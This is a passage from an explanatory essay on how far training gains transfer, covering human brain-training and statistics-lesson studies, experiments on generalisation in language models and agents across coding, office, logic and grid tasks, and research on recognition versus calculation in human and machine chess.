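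Green and colleagues could answer that an untried programme may succeed. Sala and colleagues grant that, strictly speaking, their results cover only the programmes and populations studied, yet they also call the lack of far transfer "an invariant of human cognition". That is a prediction about future programmes, and the record so far makes it reasonable, at least for short courses of mental exercise.

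### A better memory or a better test-taker

The near-transfer gain of about 0.19 could mean that training enlarged people's working memory, or that it taught them ways of handling one type of test. Some evidence for the second explanation comes from experiments in which people learned a visualisation strategy for the n-back task. Gobet and Sala describe one in which the strategy improved some scores on new versions of n-back but not scores on memory tasks with a different structure.

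Sala and colleagues also favour this explanation. Working-memory capacity strongly predicts fluid reasoning, and it also predicts performance at school and work. If training had raised capacity, at least some of these should also have improved.

Studies with several tests of each ability can separate the two possibilities. A common statistical model treats a person's score on test $j$ as partly due to a general ability and partly due to skills that only this test needs. If training changes the ability by $\Delta\eta$ and the specific skills by $\Delta s_j$, the gain is

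$$\Delta x_j = \lambda_j \, \Delta\eta + \Delta s_j,$$

where the loading $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test depends on the ability. Suppose three reasoning tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. A rise of 0.5 in reasoning ability should then produce gains of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. If the gains turn out to be 0.45, 0 and 0, people have learned something about the first test. A researcher who simply averaged the three would report a gain of 0.15 and might take it for a small improvement in reasoning. A researcher who used only the first test would report an even larger one.

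Fransen (2024), in *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer*, discusses a study of footballers who trained with NeuroTracker, a program in which users track moving objects on a screen. Nine players trained and seven were active controls. Coaches' ratings of passing improved more for the trained players than for the controls, but ratings of dribbling and shooting did not. The researchers concluded that the training had transferred to the pitch. Fransen calls this premature, because the sample was small and neither the players nor the researchers were blind to who had trained. A benefit on one measure out of three could also have arisen by chance, even if the training had no effect.

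Gobet and Sala also use the far-transfer results to argue against theories of general learning mechanisms. One of these is Taatgen's idea that practice on one task trains small mental steps that many other tasks use, which they argue should make far transfer common. Taatgen could reply that adults have already practised those steps so much that a few more weeks add nothing, as with simple addition. But then children should gain more than adults from memory training, and the average far-transfer effect was 0.01 for typically developing children and 0.09 for adults, compared with active controls and before correction for publication bias.

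### Teaching a rule instead of training an ability

The psychologist Douglas Detterman had reached a similarly bleak view in 1993, before these meta-analyses. In "The Case for the Prosecution: Transfer as Epiphenomenon", Detterman wrote that almost all reviewers agreed that little transfer occurs. Econlib's *More golden advice from Douglas Detterman* (2011) quotes the chapter's practical advice, "if you want people to learn something, teach it to them." Detterman advised against teaching something else and hoping that pupils would work out what they were really supposed to learn. A reader of the Econlib post asked what to do when there is no established procedure to teach. A lecturer can teach existing economic theory directly, but it is much less clear how to teach somebody to invent a new theory.

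The psychologist Richard Nisbett and colleagues produced the best-known evidence on the other side. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) gave people brief lessons on the law of large numbers, the rule that a large sample usually reflects a population better than a small one. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Education and a Civil Society* describes how such a lesson can work in less than an hour using only urns of coloured balls. In one of the everyday problems, Catherine has an excellent meal at a restaurant and is disappointed when she goes back. A statistical answer is that an outstanding meal is partly luck, so the next one will probably be worse. Fong and colleagues found that the lessons made people reason statistically more often and better.

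Longer education seems to have such effects too. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988) complained that psychologists had rejected formal discipline on "rather scant evidence". They tested graduate students of law, medicine, psychology and chemistry on problems involving statistics, confounded variables (causes that are hard to separate because they occur together) and the logic of "if" statements. Training in psychology and medicine had large effects on statistical and methodological reasoning, while training in chemistry had no effect on any of the three kinds of problem.

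Sala and colleagues argue that since years of school have only a modest effect on general cognitive ability, a few weeks of training are unlikely to do more. That is a good reason to doubt brain-training advertisements. But even if a few weeks of training do nothing, years of education might still have an effect.

The length of the training can't be the whole explanation, though, because a lesson of less than an hour succeeded where weeks of n-back practice failed. The lesson taught a rule that the test problems required. On Barnett and Ceci's dimensions, urns and restaurants are far apart in knowledge domain, but the learned skill is a general principle that applies to both, as refraction applied at either depth of water in Judd's experiment. Detterman could even count this as teaching people the thing one wants them to learn. The memory drills had the much more ambitious aim of improving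 reasoning on problems that share no particular rule with the drills.

The results for graduate students are harder to interpret than the laboratory results because students choose their own fields. People who choose psychology may already be more inclined to learn statistics. But all four groups spent years on demanding courses, so the chemistry students serve as a rough active control group. Their lack of improvement suggests that the content of the psychology and medical courses mattered, not just the hard study.

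For any learner, a gain on a distant test is evidence of transfer only if it exceeds the gain of a comparable learner with equal training in something else. Language models need this comparison even if placebo effects are not a concern, because almost any further training might teach a model to answer in the form that scores well on a test. A developer who trains a model to repair bugs and then reports better scores on medical questions should also train a second copy of the model, for just as long, on material unrelated to coding or medicine, and test it on the same medical questions.

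## How far training gains travel in language models and agents

Researchers can train identical copies of a language model in different ways and give them all the same tests, but they rarely know everything the model learned in pretraining. Most experiments therefore measure what a specific course of further training adds to a model whose earlier learning is only partly known.

### Five distances from the same problem

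Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, measured the gain from training at five distances from the training problems. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on 64 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition website. Each of these problems, which they call seeds, has a short story and a specified input and output, and the model must write a program that passes a set of tests. Before training, the model could solve each seed at least once in eight attempts, but not reliably.

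At the nearest level, D0, the model solves the seed problem in Python. Each further level shares less with the seed. D1 asks for the same program in C++, so the form of the code changes. D2 replaces the story completely but keeps the computation, input format, solution and tests. D3 uses a different problem that needs the same category of algorithm, and D4 uses a recent problem chosen without regard to the seed.

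These distances do not depend on how well any model performs, so the definition of "far" is not circular. Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar the problems' wording is to the seed's, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average is 1.00 at D1, 0.51 at D2, 0.37 at D3 and 0.35 at D4. The last two figures are nearly the same, so the shared category of algorithm separates D3 from D4.

The D3 and D4 problems are also harder than the seeds, which would make any method look worse at a distance. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare the trained model with the original model on the same problems, and divide the gain by the room for improvement:

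$$\text{Gain}_n(i) = \frac{r_i(M_S) - r_i(M)}{1 - r_i(M)}$$

Here $r_i(M)$ is the original model's pass rate at level $i$, and $r_i(M_S)$ is its pass rate after training on the seeds. On this measure, a rise from 0.80 to 0.90 counts as much as a rise from 0 to 0.50.

### Matching on recall

Zhang and colleagues tested whether gains transfer further from supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions or from reinforcement learning. They tested each model repeatedly during training and compared the two methods at points where the models solved about the same share of seeds. If they had compared only the finished models, they could have mistaken better learning of the seeds for better transfer. The table gives pass rates when each model solved about 0.7 of the seeds, with normalised gains in brackets.

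| Level | Original model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| D0, the seed itself | 0.26 | 0.69 (58.1%) | 0.71 (61.4%) |
| D1, in C++ | 0.24 | 0.44 (26.3%) | 0.63 (50.5%) |
| D2, new story | 0.29 | 0.29 (0.0%) | 0.43 (19.9%) |
| D3, same category of algorithm | 0.24 | 0.18 (−7.9%) | 0.32 (11.1%) |
| D4, unrelated problem | 0.22 | 0.20 (−2.6%) | 0.34 (15.5%) |

The most striking result is at D2. The new story is a surface perturbation, meaning a change that leaves the correct solution the same, yet it wiped out all the gains from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had apparently taught the model to recognise the problem by its wording. On the original seeds, both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning made the model much less likely to choose the wrong algorithm. Under the new stories, the fine-tuned model chose wrongly almost as often as the untrained one, while the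 model trained by reinforcement learning kept most of its improvement.

Matching the models on recall rules out the possibility that reinforcement learning transferred further only because the model had learned the seeds more thoroughly. It does not equalise the amount of training or the source of the solutions. Fine-tuning used solutions the model had not written, whereas reinforcement learning used the model's own attempts. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions, more of the gain survived from D2 onwards. The share of C++ programs that failed to compile fell from 17.6% to 6.8%, close to the 5.5% for reinforcement learning. Part of reinforcement learning's advantage therefore seems to come from training on the model's own solutions.

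Zhang and colleagues also calculate a near-far gap, the average normalised gain at D1 and D2 minus the average at D3 and D4. At the matched point, the gap is 18.4 percentage points for fine-tuning and 21.9 for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the better method, and its gap is larger because it produced such large gains on the near problems. A method that taught nothing would have a gap of zero, so the gap is useful only alongside the gains at each level.

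The gains at D3 and D4 need more caution. Reinforcement learning raised the pass rate by 0.08 at D3, where problems shared a category of algorithm with the seeds, and by 0.12 at D4, where they didn't have to. If the model had learned the seeds' algorithms and reapplied them, the gain should have been larger at D3. It may instead have learned something that helps with any competition problem, such as checking a program before submitting it. Each level also had only 64 problems, so a gain of 0.08 is about five problems. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 256 seeds, reinforcement learning kept its lead at D1 and a smaller one at D2, but the methods converged at D3 and D4. They converged in a second model too. Reinforcement learning's advantage is therefore well supported only for near transfer.

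Adding hints about the key idea during reinforcement learning helped the model learn the seeds faster, but did not help it transfer further. It solved 60% of the seeds after 60 training steps instead of 170, then did worse at D3 and D4 than the model trained without hints.

### From office work to software

Even D4 stays within competitive programming. An experiment at Surge AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, found transfer across a wider gap. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars, web research and similar work. A typical successful attempt took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. None of the tasks involved software engineering, yet the model's pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

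That is a net gain of about 42 tasks out of 731. Ritchie and colleagues report that only the trained model solved 77 tasks, so only the original model must have solved about 35. A split this uneven would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. The two models do differ, but a single training run can't show how much the result would vary across repeated runs.

Ritchie and colleagues attribute the gain to what they call goal-directed execution, the ability to stay on track through a long task. They divide it into choosing the right immediate goal, keeping an accurate picture of the situation, holding on to the original requirements, and checking that the work is done. In one scheduling task, the original model identified a course that didn't meet the requirement that every course be at second-year level. Later, while repairing an overloaded semester, it chose that course and declared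 the schedule valid. In a coding task, it wrote a correct parser and then broke it to satisfy an outdated test. The trained model avoided both mistakes.

The figures for all 731 coding tasks fit this account. The model ran a formal test in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%. It looked things up about as often as before but reread less, with repeated material falling from 22.5% to 14.3%.

The case studies are weaker evidence. Ritchie and colleagues picked only tasks that the original model had failed and the trained model had passed, then looked for where the attempts diverged. Almost any such pair will show the successful model choosing a better goal or checking its work more carefully. The 35 or so tasks that the original model passed and the trained model failed would have been a good test, because the account predicts fewer such lapses there.

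The training also had more in common with coding than the title suggests. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes the same run and lists terminals and bash, a command-line language programmers use constantly, among the training tools. But if familiarity with the command line were the main cause of the gain, one would expect an improvement of more than 2.8 points on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of difficult command-line tasks. The paper also discloses that an attempt meeting fewer than half of a task's criteria could still earn up to 40% of the full reward for making tool calls, finishing normally and using several tools. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model giving up less often, though this can't easily explain the increase in testing, which was not named in the reward.

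Another possible cause is the first stage of training. Before reinforcement learning, the model imitated 3,000 successful attempts at the office tasks by a different model, Kimi K2.6. A later Kimi model solves 60.1% of SWE-Bench Pro, so the teacher was probably a much better programmer than the student. The student may have picked up working habits that help with programming by imitating the teacher's office work. Mehta and colleagues say the experiment was not designed to separate the effects of the two stages.

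The experiment cannot exclude any of these possibilities, because its only comparison is with the original model, which is a passive control.

### A follow-up on coding tasks

The company's next experiment stayed closer to its target. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained a stronger model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,000 changes to existing software projects and 700 command-line tasks. There was no imitation stage. The reward was the fraction of requested checks that the work passed, but on the software projects it dropped to zero if the agent broke anything that had worked before:

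$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{all existing tests pass}] \times \frac{\text{requested checks passed}}{\text{requested checks}}$$

They tested the model on six benchmarks, four of which came out after they had collected the training tasks.

| Benchmark | Main difference from the training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Same format | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | Larger features | 31.0% | 43.4% |
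| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Unfamiliar scaffold | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder tasks, open internet | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Revised version of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | Builds lasting hours, unfamiliar scaffold | 5.0% | 25.0% |

Most of this is near transfer, since both the training and the tests consist of programming through a command line, with automatic grading. The main exception is task length, because experts estimate that some SWE-Marathon projects would take a person up to 400 hours, and nothing in the training was on that scale. The gain there was from one project to five out of 20, which looks large but amounts to only four more projects.

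The gains do not shrink steadily with distance from the training. SWE-Bench Pro is as close to the training as any of the benchmarks, yet it shows the smallest gain in percentage points. The model closed only 12% of its remaining gap there, against 45% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. That contrast may be unreliable because the "before" score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 came from an outside tester. On DeepSWE, Surge AI measured 26.5% for the original model, while the public leaderboard gives 31.0% with the same scaffold. Differences in set-up or luck can therefore shift a score by 4.5 points without any training, about as much as the whole gain on SWE-Bench Pro. Mehta and colleagues used the higher figure for DeepSWE, which makes their result there conservative. The pooled improvement across the benchmarks is statistically significant (p < 0.001).

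### Taught or elicited

Office tasks contain nothing about how a particular database or parser works, so the knowledge needed for the newly solved software tasks must have come from earlier training. Ritchie and colleagues accept this and suggest that their training made the model apply that knowledge more reliably. This would be elicitation, which means bringing out an ability a model already has rather than teaching it a new one.

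The follow-up supports the same conclusion. When the original Kimi model failed a DeepSWE task, it typically still passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one case, it built nearly everything in a 20-requirement specification correctly but put two functions in the wrong place, so it failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model put them where the specification required. Since the original model could already write nearly all of that software, it would be odd to say that the training taught it how.

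It is harder to decide whether the working habits were new. The original Qwen model already ran formal tests in more than a third of its attempts, so training made an existing habit more common. But a person who double-checks everything after an apprenticeship has surely learned something, even if they occasionally double-checked before.

Repeated attempts offer a more direct test. If a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

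$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

If training raises a model's first-attempt score but the original model catches up when given many tries, the training has mostly made existing solutions more likely. Many tries can make a large difference: a model that solves a task only 5% of the time will succeed at least once in 32 attempts about 81% of the time. Mehta and colleagues cite a 2025 argument by Yue and colleagues that much of the gain from reinforcement learning on reasoning problems comes from making existing solutions more likely.

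Surge AI published no such comparison for the office-trained model on SWE-Bench Pro. On Toolathlon, a test of work across many software tools, the trained model led by 9.6 points with one attempt and 10.2 points with four. This is only weak evidence against pure elicitation, because four attempts is a small number and the surviving records don't show exactly how they were combined into a score.

A failure to catch up would not settle the question either. Zhang and colleagues ran part of their experiment on problems that the original model had failed 32 times in a row, and reinforcement learning still eventually found some solutions. But a model with a 1% chance of success will fail 32 times in a row 72% of the time. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already produces occasionally, so it always starts from something the model could do. Raising a solution's probability from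 1% to 50% is as good as a new ability for a user who gets one attempt. But the difference between eliciting an ability and creating one matters when predicting how the model will do on tasks far from anything it has done or seen in training, because elicitation can only make solutions more likely if the model could already produce them.

### From one environment to another

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models in five text-based simulated environments, one at a time. The agent looks for a product in an online shop in WebShop, answers questions with a search engine in SearchQA, makes objects by Minecraft's rules in TextCraft, does household chores in ALFWorld, and moves around a grid in BabyAI.

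Gains transferred well within an environment but mostly not between environments. Training the larger model on only the easy WebShop tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Training in one environment raised the score there by 15 to 79 points, while the average change in the other four ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 6.7.

Xi and colleagues compare each agent with the untrained model, but their agents can also serve as active controls for one another, because they had the same kind of reinforcement learning with different content. After training on SearchQA, a question-answering task, the larger model's score on BabyAI, a grid-navigation task, rose from 67.0 to 80.3. The agents trained on shopping, crafting and chores also improved on BabyAI, to an average of 76.7, only 3.6 points below the SearchQA agent. Most of the SearchQA agent's 13-point gain therefore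 came from something that any of these training courses provided, perhaps practice at issuing commands in the required form.

The effect of training in one environment on performance in another also depended on the model. BabyAI training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4 but lowered the larger model's from 28.6 to 10.3, which is severe negative transfer. A table showing which skills help others would be hard to reuse across models, even within the same family.

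In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B in one of four environments and tested them in the others. Transfer was mostly negative, with 16 of 18 scores in unfamiliar environments falling. They proposed that two properties of the training environment limit the loss: how much text the agent has to read at each step, and how many steps a task takes. The puzzle Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes around a grid, ranks high on both. Training on it lowered scores less overall than training on ALFWorld, which is more realistic but gives the agent much less to read. In SciWorld, a simulated laboratory, the model scored 18.0% before training, 13.0% after Sokoban and 10.0% after ALFWorld, although ALFWorld's chores resemble the laboratory tasks more closely than Sokoban does.

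Four environments are too few to establish two causes, but Liu and colleagues tested one of them by experiment. They added irrelevant sentences to what the agent read, such as the colour of a wall, and left the rest of the task unchanged. This is a better comparison than most because both versions of the model were trained on the same skill. After training on WebShop with the distractions, for example, the model scored 17.8% on ALFWorld, compared with 10.8% after training without them. The gains are modest. By the published figures, only one of the 15 scores after training with distractions was higher than the model's score before training, so the distractions mainly limit the drop in performance after training.

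Step-by-step reasoning during training mattered more. A model trained on ALFWorld without writing out any reasoning scored 77.0% there, compared with 73.0% for a model that reasoned. In WebShop, however, the model without reasoning scored 0.8% and the other 15.2%. A model can evidently do very well in one environment through recognition, and its score there does not show that it will do poorly in another.

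Xi and colleagues found small average gains where Liu and colleagues found losses. The teams used different models and different versions of some tasks, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. Xi and colleagues also trained models in several environments, either one after another or mixed together, and report better overall results with little forgetting. This kind of training is closer to how developers train commercial agents.

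### Logic exercises and mathematics

The best-controlled case of transfer to a different subject comes from logic. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, generated exercises in which a model reads a list of facts and rules and picks the one conclusion that follows. In a simple version, every rule has the form "if Alice is a cat, then Alice is a mammal". Richer versions add "and", "not", "or" and rules that apply to everyone. Many of the words are invented, so the model can't rely on what it already knows about things like cats.

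Reinforcement learning on the richest version raised the small model Qwen3-4B's average score on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general reasoning from 49.4% to 60.1%. Models trained on the two simplest versions levelled off at about 52%. After roughly 100 training steps each, the gain was 6.3 points with the richest logic and 2.3 with the simplest. The model trained on the simplest logic serves as an active control, so the four-point difference depends on what the exercises contained. Wang and colleagues also found that neither rewards unrelated to correctness nor supervised fine-tuning produced the improvement.

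This result is consistent with the failure of n-back practice to raise reasoning scores, because the mathematical problems require the model to combine conditions and rule out alternatives, which the exercises taught or at least drilled. Here too, training may have elicited an ability the model already had. The model began to write much longer chains of reasoning during training, and Qwen3-4B also comes in a version that already reasons at length.

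The skill had limits even within the exercises. A model trained on proofs up to a certain depth could handle somewhat deeper ones, but at about three times that depth its accuracy fell to chance.

### Models with known training data

The surest way to know what a model was trained on is to train it from scratch. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025), researchers trained two-layer transformers to say which points in a random network of 20 points are connected, directly or through others. The models were almost perfect on new random networks of the same sort. Their score fell nearly to zero on networks made of two separate chains, or of two separate groups in which every point links to every other. Larger models failed as well. A network counted as solved only if the model got all 190 pairs of points right, so a model with 98% of pairs right would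 solve only about 2% of networks if its errors were independent. Even so, a model that had learned to trace connections should have solved the networks made of two chains.

*Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) reports a similar collapse, which was worse when the structure of the problems changed than when only their length did. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), however, a model trained to follow chains for at most four steps also followed longer ones. The outcome seems to depend on whether the training examples make the general method easier to learn than a shortcut.

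In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models, so only the fine-tuning data are fully known. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A program generates endless variations on each rule. The researchers trained one group of models on grids of up to 15 by 15 squares and another on grids larger than 16 by 16, using the same 123 families of rules, and tested both groups on both sizes.

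| Model | Trained small, tested small | Trained small, tested large | Trained large, tested large | Trained large, tested small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.5% | 24.3% | 65.0% | 51.4% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 53.1% | 12.7% | 42.4% | 36.4% |
| T5Gemma | 64.4% | 5.9% | 33.9% | 45.0% |

The same model scored 24.3% on large grids after training on small ones and 65.0% after training on large ones, so the difficulty of large grids alone doesn't explain the lower score. Nor does a lack of practice with the rules. Most people would consider a bigger grid one small change, and so very near transfer, but it also means much longer text, so it may amount to several changes for the model. Transfer from large grids to small ones worked better than the reverse, so transfer distance again depends on the direction.

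### Near or far, and compared with what

The table classifies the main results by Barnett and Ceci's dimensions, as far as those apply to a model, and gives the comparison each experiment allows.

| Training and test | Near on | Far on | Trained comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed problems to C++ or a new story (Zhang and colleagues) | Domain, purpose, method of solution | Nothing; only the form or story changes | Another training method, matched on recall |
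| Office tasks to SWE-Bench Pro (Ritchie and colleagues) | Tools, working alone, automatic grading | Knowledge domain | None |
| Coding tasks to newer coding benchmarks (Mehta and colleagues) | Domain, modality, purpose | Length, in one benchmark | None |
| One text environment to another (Xi and colleagues; Liu and colleagues) | Modality | Domain, available actions | Agents trained in other environments |
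| Logic to mathematics and science (Wang and colleagues) | Modality, short checkable answers | Knowledge domain | Simpler logic, equal training steps |
| Small grids to large ones (Nishat and colleagues) | Domain, rules, format | Nothing; only the size changes | Models trained on large grids |

No result in the table is far on every dimension. The jump from office work to software is the widest between subjects that produced a gain on practical work, but it is one of the two results without an actively trained comparison. Researchers could provide one by training a second copy of the Qwen model on office tasks that take only one or two steps. It would imitate the same number of Kimi's attempts as the first, then get the same amount of reinforcement learning with the same reward for effort. If the second copy also gained five or six points on SWE-Bench Pro, the length and complexity of the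 original tasks could not explain the first copy's gain.

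## Recognition and calculation in chess, human and machine

Researchers can estimate what a chess player has seen before without access to a person's memory or a language model's training data. They can use databases of millions of games to look up how often a position has occurred in serious play. The rules are fixed, and chess programs much stronger than any human can grade every move. Psychologists have long used chess to study how experts combine recognition with calculation, a form of flexible reasoning in which a player works out possible moves and replies before choosing.

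### How experts choose a move

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied how strong players chose a move. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011) summarises the results. Players of different strengths hardly differed in how far ahead they looked or how many moves they considered. But after five seconds, they already differed in how well they understood a position. De Groot concluded that knowledge mattered more than search.

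William Chase and Herbert Simon developed this idea in 1973. They had players rebuild a position from memory after seeing it for five seconds, and copy another position that stayed in view. A master placed the pieces in larger groups than weaker players did. They called these groups chunks, and proposed that a chunk holds at most five or six pieces and that some chunks remind the player of useful information, such as which moves tend to be good in that type of position. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master's advantage in recall almost disappeared, so the master did not have a better memory in general.

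That experiment shows what recall depends on, but players also have to choose moves. The psychologist Dennis Holding pointed out that de Groot had mostly compared grandmasters with candidate masters, who are already about 600 rating points above the average player. Such a narrow comparison could easily miss a difference in how much players search. Later studies that included weaker players consistently found that stronger players search more, although in some cases grandmasters searched much less than masters.

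Guillermo Campitelli and Fernand Gobet suspected that these results conflicted because researchers had used positions of different complexity. They chose very complex positions and found that stronger players looked much further ahead and considered many more possibilities. Some of the figures were ten times as high as in earlier research. They concluded that experts rely mostly on recognition when a position is simple or time is short, but search extensively when a position is complex and they have enough time. Experts will therefore seem to calculate very little in a test with easy positions or a fast clock.

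Recognition and calculation are not cleanly separated even in a slow game with a complex position. Chunks help a player choose which moves to calculate and judge the resulting positions, so an observer can't tell from the chosen move how much each process contributed.

### Openings as stored search

Another approach is to test experts on patterns they know less well. Merim Bilalić and colleagues gave players positions from openings (the first phase of the game) that they did not specialise in. The players did worse than on their own openings, both at recalling positions and at solving problems, by about one standard deviation of chess skill. This is 200 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76%.

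Chassy and Gobet describe this as a grandmaster playing at the level of a master. Vaci and Bilalić (2016), in *Chess databases as a research vehicle in psychology*, put the loss outside a speciality at almost two standard deviations, in a summary that also draws on experts in other fields. (They report an even larger loss when a familiar but inferior solution comes to mind first.)

By either figure, most of the skill carries over. A grandmaster rated 2500 who plays like a 2300 still has 800 of the 1,000 points that separate them from an average player. But the experiment can't show whether those 800 points come from calculation or from chunks that occur in many openings.

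Chassy and Gobet tried to measure the most specialised kind of knowledge directly. They compared 76,562 games played in 2008 by people rated from 1600 to 2399 with a large tree of known opening moves. They credited the player who first left the tree with knowing the moves up to that point. Stronger players stayed in the tree longer. They combined this depth with an assumed number of alternatives at each turn to estimate that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves.

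The estimate is rough. It counts every move that agrees with the books as memorised, although a strong player can also find such a move by thinking. It can also miss moves a player has memorised, because the player may leave the books on purpose to surprise an opponent.

Chassy and Gobet call opening knowledge "compiled search", because players reuse the results of analysis that others did over decades. A memorised move can be as good as a calculated one, since somebody calculated it earlier. But it works only in the position it was worked out for, whereas a principle or a tactical idea can help in many positions.

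### Networks that play without searching

A neural network can store the results of search on a much larger scale. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took about 530 million positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, evaluate each legal move for a twentieth of a second. This took roughly 8,864 days of computing. They then trained networks to predict the evaluations. To play, a network rates every legal move and picks the highest-rated one, without searching through the replies.

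The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Its rating against other programs was 2299. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Remembering whole positions can't explain that result, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data. But the puzzles came from the same kind of chess as the training games, so the transfer was near.

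Chess960 was a harder test because it shuffles the starting order of the pieces behind the pawns, which makes memorised openings useless. Ruoss and colleagues' smallest network was rated 2054 in standard chess against other programs, but only 1539 in Chess960. Lichess rates the two games separately, so the 515-point difference is large but not an exact measure of lost skill. These results are now mainly of historical interest because they concern small networks built only for chess.

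Puzzle scores can also exaggerate a network's chess ability. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained a tiny network on 13.3 million puzzle positions. It found the right move in 81.7% of positions from puzzles held out of training, all of them forced checkmates in up to three moves. ChessGPT, a language model over a hundred times larger and trained on games, puzzles and chess websites, found it in 27.9%. A second copy of the tiny network, trained only on positions from games between versions of Stockfish, found the right move in 2.2% of the puzzle positions. Tang treats the high scores of such models as evidence of pattern-matching. The comparison between the two copies is weak evidence for this, because the second was trained on about 244 times fewer positions. Still, a network can clearly solve many puzzles without being able to do anything else.

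### Legal moves and good moves on strange boards

A player can know the rules of chess without playing well, so Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) measured rule knowledge and playing strength separately in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They removed every position in which one side had more pieces of a type than it starts with, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. They trained a network on Stockfish's preferred moves in the remaining positions, then tested it on the kinds of position they had removed and on others that cannot occur in a normal game. The network was free to choose illegal moves.

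| Test positions | Legal moves | Same as Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Two to four rooks and 3 to 15 knights against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

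The network had evidently learned rules that it could apply to unfamiliar boards. About nine in ten of its moves were legal even in the set that included boards with 15 white knights, which no legal game can produce because White starts with two knights and has only eight pawns to promote.

The quality of the moves is harder to judge from the table. At the start of a game many moves are about equally good, so a move that differs from Stockfish's first choice isn't necessarily a mistake. On the boards full of knights, White is so far ahead that almost any sensible move should win eventually. Puzzles are a better test because each has only one good move. The network found Stockfish's first choice in 70.5% of ordinary puzzles and 67.7% of puzzles with unfamiliar combinations of pieces, so the unfamiliar material alone reduced its accuracy only slightly.

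Results from full games were mixed. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. On Lichess, where it played both people and programs, its ratings were 1550 and 1571 respectively, so it seemed to lose nothing in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish searches in the same way whatever the starting position, whereas people rely on memorised openings and so also get worse in Chess960. If that is right, the network's steady rating against people hides a loss that its opponents shared, because a rating on altered tasks always depends on how well the opponents transfer too.

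The network did worst in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. Horde requires a new strategy because it changes what counts as winning. The network still made legal moves 96% of the time, but it came last in the tournament, and its Lichess rating was higher than that of only 8.4% of players.

### Familiar, near and random positions

General-purpose language models have learned chess from text. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested several of them on three sets of 500 positions, called familiar, near and random here. Each familiar position occurs in at least 1,000 games in a database of games between strong players. To create the near positions, a program played ten random legal moves for each side from the normal starting position and kept the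 result only if it was not in the database. To create the random positions, it placed the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random on the board, subject to basic validity checks.

Each model received the position as a line of text and had to return one move with a short justification. Stockfish then graded the move in centipawns, or hundredths of the value of a pawn. If $e_{\text{before}}$ and $e_{\text{after}}$ are its evaluations for the side that is moving, the loss is

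$$\ell = \min\big(\max(0,\; e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}}),\; 1000\big).$$

A loss under 10 means the move is about as good as Stockfish's own, and a loss well over 100 indicates a blunder. An illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000.

Every model did worst on the random positions. With minimal reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash made illegal moves in 0.2% of familiar positions, 8.2% of near ones and 51.6% of random ones, and its average loss rose from 14.0 to 207.2 to 728.6. With extended reasoning turned off, Claude Opus 4.6's rate of illegal moves rose from 2.2% to 17.0% to 72.0%. GPT-5 did far better with moderate reasoning, but its average loss still rose from 11.72 in familiar positions to 298.81 in random ones, or about the value of a knight or bishop per move.

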